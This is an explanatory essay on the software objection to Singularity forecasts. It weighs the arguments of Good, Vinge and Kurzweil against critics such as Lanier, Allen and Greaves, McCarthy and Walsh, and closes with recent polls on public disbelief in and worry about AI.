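# Human-Level Hardware and Human-Level Software: The Common Objection to the Technological Singularity

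## What the Singularity claim says about hardware and software

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which machines more intelligent than humans drive technological change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Its advocates have long argued that because computers become faster and cheaper every year, they will at some point match the human brain. Many people raise the software objection, which is that a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that thinks, and nobody knows how to write one. This objection was already common when Kurzweil (2005) made his book-length case for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near*, and he answered it in a section headed "The Criticism from Software".

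Whether the objection succeeds depends first on what the advocates claimed. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) did most to shape the claim, and each gave computing power a different role in it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word goes back to the 1950s. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, instead compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where nothing becomes infinite but past which an outside observer has difficulty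 seeing.

Most versions of the Singularity claim rely on a mechanism described by Good (1965) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who criticizes the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls this perhaps its best-known form. The argument assumes that the first such machine already exists and gives no figure for computing speed.

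Good mentions speed only when he describes how the first such machine might work. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a collection of passages from his writing, includes his guess that computer pulses would run about a million times faster than the brain's. He still concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once. He also thought that designers would first need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". So the design of the machine was already an unsolved research problem in the oldest of the three statements. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did.

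In a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better hardware. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and "based largely on this trend" he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended in 2026.

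Kurzweil's definition is broader. He describes the Singularity as a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and in which people merge with their machines. He predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, usually quoted as 2029, and that the Singularity would come in 2045. In the Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil took a pass as the sign of human-level AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Other authors set the bar for human-level AI elsewhere, some much higher. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. The New Republic's review, *The Prophet*, quotes his prediction that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold" by 2045.

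### Moore's law and the price of computing

The hardware trend behind these dates is usually called Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, onto a chip every 24 months. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so at Moore's pace a thousandfold gain takes twenty years.

Forecasters care more about how much computing speed a given sum of money buys than about the number of switches. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation. By his figures, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the trend began long before the chip. Kurzweil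 expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019 and argued that some other technology would then keep lowering the price of computing, as transistors had done after vacuum tubes.

There is reason to doubt that Kurzweil's hardware trends will continue. According to Thorstad, who draws on a review by economists, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained Moore's law only by using far more labour and capital. He reports that many forecasters expect the law to end in the 2020s, and that most of the others think it already has. The software objection doesn't depend on these doubts about hardware, and could hold even if all of Kurzweil's curves were correct.

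The literature measures computing speed in several units. Writers in the 1990s used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Later writers mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. Kurzweil uses calculations per second (cps), and his working figure for the brain is 10<sup>16</sup> cps. The units do not convert exactly, since a single instruction on a modern chip can set off many arithmetic operations. But estimates of the brain's speed differ by several powers of ten, so the comparisons are rough anyway.

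His date of 2045 follows from that figure by multiplication. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation:

- Ten billion people at 10<sup>16</sup> cps each come to 10<sup>26</sup> cps for the whole of humanity.
- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10<sup>17</sup> cps. The world will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of that size, so each year's new computers will add at least 10<sup>26</sup> cps. That equals humanity.
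- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10<sup>26</sup> cps. A year's new computers will then have a billion times humanity's capacity, and Kurzweil judged this a large enough change to deserve the name.

AI Impacts notes that the calculation compares one year's production of computers with the whole existing stock of brains. It also sees no clear reason why the break should come at a factor of one billion rather than a decade earlier, when machines would equal all of humanity. The calculation also leaves out software, which is a larger gap for anyone who holds the software objection.

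### What counts as software

In this debate, "software" means everything other than the machine itself that makes the machine behave intelligently. The most familiar part is algorithms, the step-by-step procedures a computer follows. A chess program, for example, has one procedure for searching through possible moves and another for judging the positions they lead to.

Knowledge is a second part, and Kurzweil tried to measure it. He estimated that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" in a field, such as board positions for a chess master or word meanings for Shakespeare. If professional knowledge makes up 1 percent of what a person knows, the total is about ten million chunks. At a million bits each, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> bits, and he expected computer memory of this size to cost a thousand dollars by around 2018. The estimate doesn't explain how the knowledge would get into that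 memory.

In modern AI, most of the software is produced through learning. A neural network is a program that passes its input through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps, and adjustable numbers called parameters determine what those steps do. Programmers write the arithmetic and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but they do not choose the parameters' values. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished parameters also count as software here, because without them the same chips running the same arithmetic produce noise.

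Training a model and running it make different demands on hardware. Running a finished model requires a computer fast enough to answer in a reasonable time, so the relevant measure is speed, in FLOP/s. Training requires a total number of operations, in FLOP, which a developer can reach quickly on a fast machine or over a longer time on a slower one. A machine that performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second performs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. It might run a given model comfortably and still need decades to train it. The phrase "a computer as powerful as the brain" is therefore ambiguous. Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> cps concerns running. It is an estimate of the speed needed to reproduce what a working brain does, and it does not include the computation that might go into finding the right program.

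### The popular argument, step by step

In the form in which many non-specialists meet it, the case for thinking machines goes like this:

1. The human brain performs some number of operations per second.
2. Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, so an affordable computer will reach that number in a year that anyone can calculate.
3. A computer that performs as many operations per second as a brain can think as well as a brain.
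4. Machines will therefore think as well as people by about that year.

The software objection is to step 3, where the word "can" is ambiguous. If it means that such a computer could think once somebody gave it the right program, a critic may accept the step, but step 4 does not follow, because the argument does not establish when that program will exist. If it means that the computer will think as soon as somebody switches it on, step 4 follows, but step 3 is false, because a fast computer does nothing without a program.

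The objection concerns how machines get to human level. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence would then grow at the accelerating pace a Singularity needs. Someone could accept either criticism and reject the other.

None of the three leading advocates asserted step 3 on its own. Good wanted a better understanding of the brain or of thought before anyone tried to design the machine. Vinge relied on the hardware curve, but he expected that devising the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". In that case, he thought, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also did not think that speed could replace design. He asked whether a dog's mind, if it ran very fast, would gain any human insight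 from a thousand years of dog life. He also described a future in which the Singularity never comes, because engineers build very powerful hardware but nothing ever "wakes up" on it.

Kurzweil was more explicit. In a sentence that AI Impacts quotes, he called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He also conceded that software improves more slowly than hardware, with programmers' productivity doubling about every six years and processor performance per dollar doubling every year. He expected hardware able to match the brain to cost a thousand dollars by around 2020, and the software to take "about a decade longer". Elsewhere in the book he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, so his dates differ by a few years. He thought the software would come mainly from studying the brain, as researchers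 worked out its methods region by region and then reproduced them in computers.

On this view, a delay in software weakens the forecast of a Singularity less than one might expect, because hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the program. Kurzweil calculated that by 2030 a thousand dollars' worth of computing would match around a thousand human brains. A program that arrived late would start on machines with far more computing power than a human brain.

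In their actual argument, the advocates therefore replace step 3 with a forecast that researchers will find the software within roughly a decade of the hardware. Kurzweil had better support for the hardware date, which he could project from a century of computing prices. For the software date he pointed to brain scanning, where he saw resolution and the volume of data doubling about once a year, and to working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. AI Impacts objects that he never puts this progress on the same scale as the progress of hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time. Kurzweil did name a number of years, but it can't be calculated from the doubling of scanning data alone, as 2020 can from the falling price of computing. The number of years also depends on how much of the data researchers turn into understanding, and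 how much understanding a working program requires.

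## The objection at its strongest: a faster computer does not supply the program

Kurzweil could calculate a date for the hardware but could only estimate one for the software, and critics have concentrated on the software. They don't all make the same claim, though. Three claims usually travel together under the software objection:

1. Brain-scale hardware, meaning a computer whose operations per second equal some estimate of the brain's, is not sufficient for human-level AI.
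2. Progress in software does not follow from progress in hardware.
3. The software that human-level AI needs is very far off.

A person can accept the earlier claims on this list and reject the later ones. Someone who expects a programmer to write the missing program next year can still agree that hardware alone is not sufficient. Someone who thinks software advances through rare, unpredictable discoveries has no grounds for saying the next one is a century away. The claims also get harder to defend as the list goes on. It takes no research to show that a computer without a program does nothing, but to defend the claim that the software is very far off, a person needs to know roughly how much remains to be discovered and how quickly researchers are discovering it.

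The leading advocates grant that hardware is not sufficient. Kurzweil conceded this in his 2005 book, and in *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge, he said that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". Vinge and Good accepted it too, so a critic who says only that a fast computer is not an intelligent one is not disagreeing with any of them. The dispute is over whether software keeps up with hardware and how long the missing software will take.

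### Lanier and the overnight index

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) argued in *One Half a Manifesto* that software does not keep up with hardware. He attacked beliefs common among his colleagues, including that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems along with their speed. If computers are to design their own successors, he wrote, someone must first write the software that starts the process, and "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software".

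His evidence came from the ordinary programs of the time. He described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, until they use up the added capacity. He admitted this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases. But he thought the basic techniques of programming had fallen well behind the chips.

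Lanier blamed much of this on what he called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends". A bridge with one loose bolt will usually stand, while one wrong character can stop a program of a million lines. Programmers therefore tend to build on top of old code that works rather than alter it, which makes early decisions very hard to reverse. Lanier (2001) gave the computer file as an example in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*. Until the early 1980s, some engineers thought that computers should not store information in separate files, and the first, unreleased version of the Macintosh had none. Then Unix, Apple and Microsoft all settled on files, and by 2001 teachers presented the file to students as if it were a fact of physics.

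To explain the problem to people without technical training, Lanier used his own laptops as an example. Around 1990 he had a program that let him search his files by their contents. To make searches fast, it first built an index of every file, as a search engine does with web pages, which took about an hour. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop with much more storage, but the indexing ran overnight.

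Lanier put Moore's law at a doubling of speed for a given cost every year and a half or so, which is about 100-fold over ten years. If "overnight" means eight hours, a machine 100 times faster ran for eight times as long, so it had about 800 times as much work to do. This was partly because he had more files, but Lanier also pointed out that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time it takes. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, as it does when a program compares every item with every other, about 28 times as much data makes 800 times as much work.

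The same mathematics limits how much a faster chip helps. If the work grows in proportion to the amount of data, a computer that is 100 times faster can handle 100 times as much data in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, it can handle only 10 times as much. If each additional item doubles the work, as happens in some searches for the best combination, it can handle only six more items.

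Lanier gave several other causes. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which laptops could read disks, so the processor spent time waiting. Larger programs contained more old code, and pieces written for different purposes conflicted in small ways. Programmers also had to release new versions quickly to keep up with new machines, and their shortcuts made the next revision harder. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

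The laptop example supports a narrower conclusion than "reverse Moore's Law" suggests. A program that re-indexed only the files that had changed would have ended the overnight wait on the old chip as well as the new one. So the software could improve, but somebody had to think of the improvement. Lanier made this point most plainly in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), where he agreed that computers were getting bigger and faster but added that "it doesn't directly follow that computer science is also improving exponentially".

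Lanier also asked whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because it is inherently so. If the difficulty is intrinsic, better programmers will not remove it. He offered what he called "metaphorical support" for this possibility, observing that in every system he knew, the parts that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He used the comparison against colleagues who imagined a neural network growing on ever faster chips until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. The comparison is suggestive, but a handful of examples can't show that the pattern holds for all systems.

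### Kurzweil's answer on reliability and speed

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's term for how people immersed in a hard problem underestimate how fast the whole field is moving. His example was the human genome. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. At a constant rate the job would have taken ten thousand years, but if output doubles every year, it takes about fourteen.

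This is a good warning against judging a growing field by its current output. But the biochemists already knew what work remained, which was to read the rest of the sequence faster and more cheaply. Nobody in 2001 knew what steps remained toward an intelligent program, so nobody could say what fraction of the work was done.

On reliability, Kurzweil quoted Lanier's statement that it is "essentially impossible" to get computers to perform complex tasks in a "reliable but modifiable way". He replied that software was already landing airplanes and monitoring patients in critical care, and that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. These cases show that complex software can be reliable, but not that it can also be easy to modify, as Lanier had asked. Landing an airplane is also a well-defined task, so engineers can specify in advance what the program must do and test it against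 that specification. Lanier himself had worked on good complex software. In his 2001 talk he recalled that the first surgical simulation took 18 years and 5,000 patients before anyone could test its usefulness. The two men therefore agreed that such software exists, and Lanier's remaining complaint was that it is slow and expensive to produce.

Kurzweil answered the complaint about slowness by inviting Lanier to try getting some work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly mainly because users keep demanding more functions, and that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users stopped. He added that speech-recognition software had become far cheaper and far more capable since 1985. Kurzweil had the stronger case here, because programs did much more in 2001 than in 1986, and Lanier exaggerated when he said software was going backwards. But Kurzweil's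 explanation also assumes that, as Lanier had said, somebody had to design the new functions that faster chips made room for.

Kurzweil's own doubling times also imply that software improves much more slowly than hardware. He gives six years for programmers' productivity and one year for the computation a processor provides per dollar. Over thirty years, programmers would become 32 times as productive, while processors would provide about a billion times as much computation for the same money. Productivity also measures how quickly people write programs they already know how to design, so it is little help in predicting when they will discover how to design an intelligent one.

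Two other parts of Kurzweil's reply address Lanier's main point more directly. Kurzweil plans to learn the methods of intelligence from the brain, and he argues that self-organizing programs, such as neural networks, can become more complex without becoming more brittle because nobody writes their rules by hand. If such programs get better when they run on faster machines, then progress in hardware does bring progress in software, and Lanier was wrong on his main point. In 2001 Kurzweil could cite speech recognition and models of the brain's hearing system in support, but nothing close to a general intelligence.

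### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more systematic case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but they rejected Kurzweil's date of 2045 and thought it was a very long way off. They were defending the hardest of the three claims.

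AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get that software in three ways: by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that none of these would succeed by 2045.

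Brain science would have to speed up enormously to explain the brain in time, and Paul Allen and Mark Greaves saw no sign of that. They thought that science advances irregularly, with some discoveries making researchers reconsider what they thought they had settled. Their examples include long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells after repeated use, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganize itself. They wrote that "truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted", a remark included in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection that reprints parts of their article.

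Allen and Greaves argued that duplicating a brain from a very good scan would not get around this problem. A scan records where the parts are, but a working model also needs to include how each part behaves. In their analogy, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not enable anyone to simulate its flight. They thought researchers knew little about this behavior in the brain and were not learning about it at an exponential rate.

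They judged that research on building an intelligence from scratch was far from its goal and was not improving exponentially either. They described the programs of the time as brittle, able to perform well within a narrow field but not outside it. One example of what these programs could not do was infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a web forum discussion of the article, one reader guessed that once a program could make that kind of inference, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Chatbots now make it easily, so the example no longer supports their view.

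Allen and Greaves called the obstacle they saw on every route the "complexity brake". As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they "require more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it, and their theories have to become more complicated. Each advance therefore makes the next one harder. The brain should be an extreme case because evolution shaped each of its structures for a particular job. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes a passage in which they contrast the brain with a computer, whose billions of transistors are identical and so need to be understood only once. A researcher who understands one region of the brain may have to start almost afresh on the next. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their statement that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

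This directly answers Kurzweil's curves for brain scanning. If the remaining questions get harder as fast as the scans improve, research can advance at a steady pace, or even slow down, despite exponentially better tools.

Whether rising difficulty stops progress or only slows it depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, made a related calculation, assuming that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. That figure is hard to reconcile with his starting point, in which the team had just designed something twice as intelligent as the team. Under the same rule and with the same amount of time, the AI's successor should be about 1.4 times as intelligent as the AI. Later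 generations would bring smaller gains, so progress would slow but not reverse. Nobody has measured whether difficulty does grow with the square of intelligence.

Allen and Greaves gave no figures for how fast the difficulty rises. AI Impacts objects that their article offers too little support for its claims about the pace of research, and that people with at least as much expertise disagree with them. We can't tell whether researchers will finish by a given year just from knowing that progress is slow and much work remains. AI Impacts makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil. The complexity brake is a good reason to distrust his date for the software, but it doesn't establish a later one.

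### Does the software need a science of the mind first?

Allen and Greaves's case depends mostly on one premise: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". If this is true, progress in brain science and psychology limits how fast AI can advance. Otherwise, engineers could build intelligent machines by other means even if the complexity brake held back neuroscience for a century.

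Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise within days. He argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. The bird analogy partly answers him, since a simulation needs an account of how the parts behave. But Cannon's argument requires knowing only how nerve cells respond to one another, which is much less than knowing how thought works. A reader in the same web forum also complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, when a machine might become intelligent in some other way.

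Evolution is a further difficulty for the premise because it produced human brains without any theory of cognition. Intelligence can therefore arise from a long process of trial and selection that nobody understands or directs. This does not show that engineers can get the same result in a reasonable time. Lanier had already looked at attempts to evolve software through simulated natural selection, and after more than a decade of that work he saw impressive isolated results but no general improvement in programs. Still, Allen and Greaves had treated a theory of cognition as a requirement, and the example of evolution makes the need for one a practical question about which methods work.

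The premise weakens Kurzweil's case more than those of most other advocates, because his plan for the software relied on understanding the brain. It counts much less against someone who expects a machine to learn its abilities from examples.

### McCarthy: fast enough machines, missing ideas

Some artificial intelligence researchers also supported the software objection. John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, held a stronger view than most outside critics. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) thought that computers had been fast enough three decades earlier, "if only we knew how to program them". One of the fastest computers of the late 1970s, the Cray-1, could perform at most about 160 million floating-point operations per second, roughly one sixty-millionth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. On McCarthy's view, hardware had not been the obstacle for decades,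 and there was no need to wait for brain-scale machines.

He gave two reasons. First, programs already had plenty of speed and memory, but their abilities matched the mechanisms of thought that their designers understood. Second, some programs could do things that children do not learn until their teens, while no program could yet do some things that two-year-olds can. A shortage of ideas would produce this pattern, because programmers would succeed at the tasks they understood and fail at the rest, whereas a general shortage of computing power would not obviously do so.

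His other reason came from games. McCarthy thought when a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level, but they did thousands of times as much computation as a human player needs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, did many millions of times as much. Programs were still "very bad players" of the board game Go, in which good players mentally divide a position into smaller ones and analyse them separately. McCarthy expected research to overcome this weakness sooner or later, and assumed it would do so through a better understanding of how people play.

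McCarthy may have been right that a human-level program for a 1970s computer is possible, but the claim is difficult to test because nobody has found such a program, and it does not explain how to find one. Heavy use of computation shows that designers lack an efficient method, but not that one exists within human reach. They might get the result sooner by using more computation than by waiting to discover such a method.

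McCarthy also did not claim that human-level AI was far away. He reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and he concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive. This is more careful than Allen and Greaves's position. If the obstacle is a missing idea, somebody might find it next year or in a century, so a confident forecast of a long delay is as hard to justify as Kurzweil's date. McCarthy thought that a "child machine" able to learn from reading and experience would eventually work, and that an AI might then raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI. He said that the two main approaches, studying human minds and studying the problems that the world presents, should both eventually succeed, although "both racers seem to be walking".

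### What speed can and cannot add

Some critics argue from the nature of speed rather than the state of research. Michael Dertouzos, then head of MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote that chips do not get smarter just because they get faster. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, replied that machines were already "getting smarter". Both statements can be true, because programmers, rather than faster chips, may have made the machines smarter.

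In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) borrows the example of the dog from Vinge, who used it even though he expected a Singularity. Walsh writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker listed domed cities, jet packs and other inventions that people confidently imagined in his childhood but that never arrived. His list is a good reason not to treat a vivid picture of the future as evidence. But Kurzweil had evidence for his hardware forecasts, and he had already conceded Pinker's point about software.

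The argument from the dog is correct about a program that does the same thing however long it runs. On a machine a thousand times faster, such a program gives the same answers a thousand times sooner, and if it has no way to reach an answer, the extra speed is useless. Other programs do better with more time. A chess program that can examine more positions looks further ahead and plays better, with no change to its code. If looking one move further multiplies the number of positions by six, a thousandfold increase in speed lets it look almost four moves further. A program that learns from examples also benefits, because a faster computer could finish in five weeks training that would otherwise take a century.

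The comparison with a dog has another weakness. A dog's brain is much smaller than a person's and organized differently, so the example cannot separate the effect of a better program from the effect of more hardware. It shows that running a small brain faster is unlikely to turn it into a human one, but it leaves open whether a much larger network with a fairly simple learning rule would acquire abilities that a small one lacks.

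Walsh accepted that computing power matters. He wrote that Moore's law had helped AI by letting programs learn faster and from more data, and he attributed recent gains in speech recognition and computer vision largely to more data and larger neural networks, both of which need more processing power. He doubted whether a higher clock speed could replace the years of experience and training on which human intelligence depends. He also expected machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty or forty years, between about 2046 and 2056, and disputed only that runaway exponential growth in their intelligence would follow.

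## Why the objection persuades non-specialists

Lanier, Allen and McCarthy had all worked with software for years when they raised the objection. People without that experience raise it too, partly because it correctly answers the popular argument, the only one most of them have heard. But many people go on to conclude that human-level AI is centuries away or will never exist. That doesn't follow from the fact that nobody has written the program yet, so why people believe it needs a separate explanation.

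### Disbelief and disapproval

People who resist the idea of a Singularity may think that it will not happen or that it should not. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the debate over AI's future, argue that the question of whether AI will transform society comes logically before the question of whether the change would be good. They describe the skeptics as a mixed group "united by their disbelief". They point out that public debate tends to skip the first question and go straight to the dangers.

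The software objection is a form of disbelief, but recent polls on AI mostly measure disapproval. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast and four in ten expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

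People can want AI to slow down because they worry about their jobs or privacy, without having any opinion about human-level AI. But anyone who seriously fears that AI will escape human control must think it could become very capable. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, disapproves of where he expects AI to go. He imagined driverless trucks running up and down the highway day and night, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "It's going to evolve".

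Some survey answers could express either attitude. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 US adult citizens choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". A skeptical person may doubt that the technology works or that the companies selling it are honest.

Support for stopping AI altogether depends heavily on a poll's wording. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A few weeks earlier, most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted development slowed, and very few wanted it stopped. Quinnipiac's option was a temporary stop, which is easier to support than a permanent one.

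### Letters, columns and a classroom

Letters to editors, magazine columns and online discussions give a better idea of how people outside the field express disbelief. The cases below are only illustrations, so they can't show how common the objection is.

In December 2005, Kevin Shapiro, who studied the neuroscience of higher mental functions, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in the magazine *Commentary*. In a letter to the editor, Kurzweil accused Shapiro of "linear thinking" and again cited the yearly doubling of data about the brain. Shapiro answered that doubling the data about how the brain looks does not double our understanding of how it works.

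David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote in to support Shapiro. Kurzweil had predicted affordable brain-scale hardware for 2020. Gelernter objected that nobody could buy such a computer in 2006 at any price, and that "no one has the vaguest idea how to build it". He also argued that thought requires emotion and emotion requires a body, so a thinking machine would need a convincing artificial body, which better electronics could not provide.

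Another reader, Harry Thayer, thought AI was impossible. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians doing original work rely on intuition rather than any known algorithm. Thayer added that nobody can teach intuition to a computer. That claim goes well beyond the software objection, because it implies that programmers would fail however long they worked. Shapiro rejected it because he thought researchers might one day discover the basic elements of human thought, though he said that programming computers to help find them was a problem "we barely know how to approach".

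A similar mixture of arguments appears in *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, an online discussion for a college class. A student with the username jrohwer had recommended a 1997 paper in which the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power of a brain in the 2020s. The professor, Paul Grobstein, was not convinced. He multiplied a trillion nerve cells by a million signals a second and got 10<sup>18</sup> MIPS, ten billion times Moravec's figure of 10<sup>8</sup>. But he had confused the units. The product is 10<sup>18</sup> instructions per second, or 10<sup>12</sup> MIPS, so on Grobstein's assumptions Moravec's figure was too low by a factor of ten thousand. The student replied that nerve cells rarely fire at their maximum rate.

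Grobstein said he had made the estimate "for fun" and that his main doubts lay elsewhere. He thought artificial neural networks could almost certainly do everything a brain does, in principle. The harder problems were working out exactly what the brain does and then writing the software. He suspected the code would be so large that it might never exist unless it emerged without anyone designing it in detail. Another student thought humans would always be able to do something computers could not, but she said the idea of computers surpassing people scared her.

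Magazine columnists have often presented the objection with more confidence. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in *In the Year 9595*, a *Scientific American* column about the October 2011 Singularity Summit, that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. He cited the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had said that researchers had a complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system but still had no idea how the worm "thinks". Shermer argued that nobody could program a machine to produce conscious thoughts because nobody knew how the human brain does it. This argument assumes that programmers need a theory of the mind first, a disputed premise that Allen and Greaves also relied on.

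*The End Is A.I*, a Popular Science column from about 2014, complained that supporters of the Singularity still believed "that intelligence can be brute-forced into existence" through processing power alone. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil believed this, but readers who had not read their books would have learned a version of the idea that the software objection easily refutes.

By 2025 some writers were making the same point about systems they could use themselves. In Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), the columnist Jerry Hildenbrand wrote that "machinery is not intelligent" and that only the programmers were doing any thinking and learning. This overlooks the fact that a neural network's parameters come from training, not from a programmer. People who think of software as instructions that someone typed have good reason to doubt that anyone could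 write a mind that way, and this may be part of the objection's appeal. Hildenbrand still expected AI to keep advancing and thought it could lead to human extinction.

### Experience with software and failed forecasts

Some explanations for this disbelief come from advocates of the Singularity who were defending themselves against critics. Even a correct explanation of why people doubt the Singularity would not show that they are wrong.

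The most ordinary explanation is that people use software every day and see it fail. Lanier made this complaint as a professional. Shermer gave a simpler example in Scientific American. At a summit where speakers predicted that computers would emulate human thought, he had to give his talk early because the computer scientist James McLurkin could not get a small swarm of robots to work. A wireless signal in the room was interfering with them, and nobody could fix it. In Popular Science, Ramez Naam said that anyone who has written code knows that a program doesn't work perfectly the first time it runs, let alone start improving itself.

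These anecdotes make the explanation plausible but do not measure its effect, and surveys offer only indirect evidence. Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of US adults never use chatbots, and that most of these non-users cite possible inaccuracies as one reason. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, a survey of 1,110 US adult citizens in July 2026, found that people who use AI a lot rate its reasoning more highly than people who rarely or never use it. Using AI may have improved their opinion of it, or people who already thought well of it may use it more. Either way, regular use of the 2026 systems does not seem to produce the disbelief this explanation predicts.

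Failed forecasts are another reason for doubt. They influence readers psychologically, but they are also evidence about the forecasters, so a reader who knows of them has good reason to discount the next confident date from AI researchers. Popular Science collects some of the best-known examples. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected human-level AI in three to eight years.

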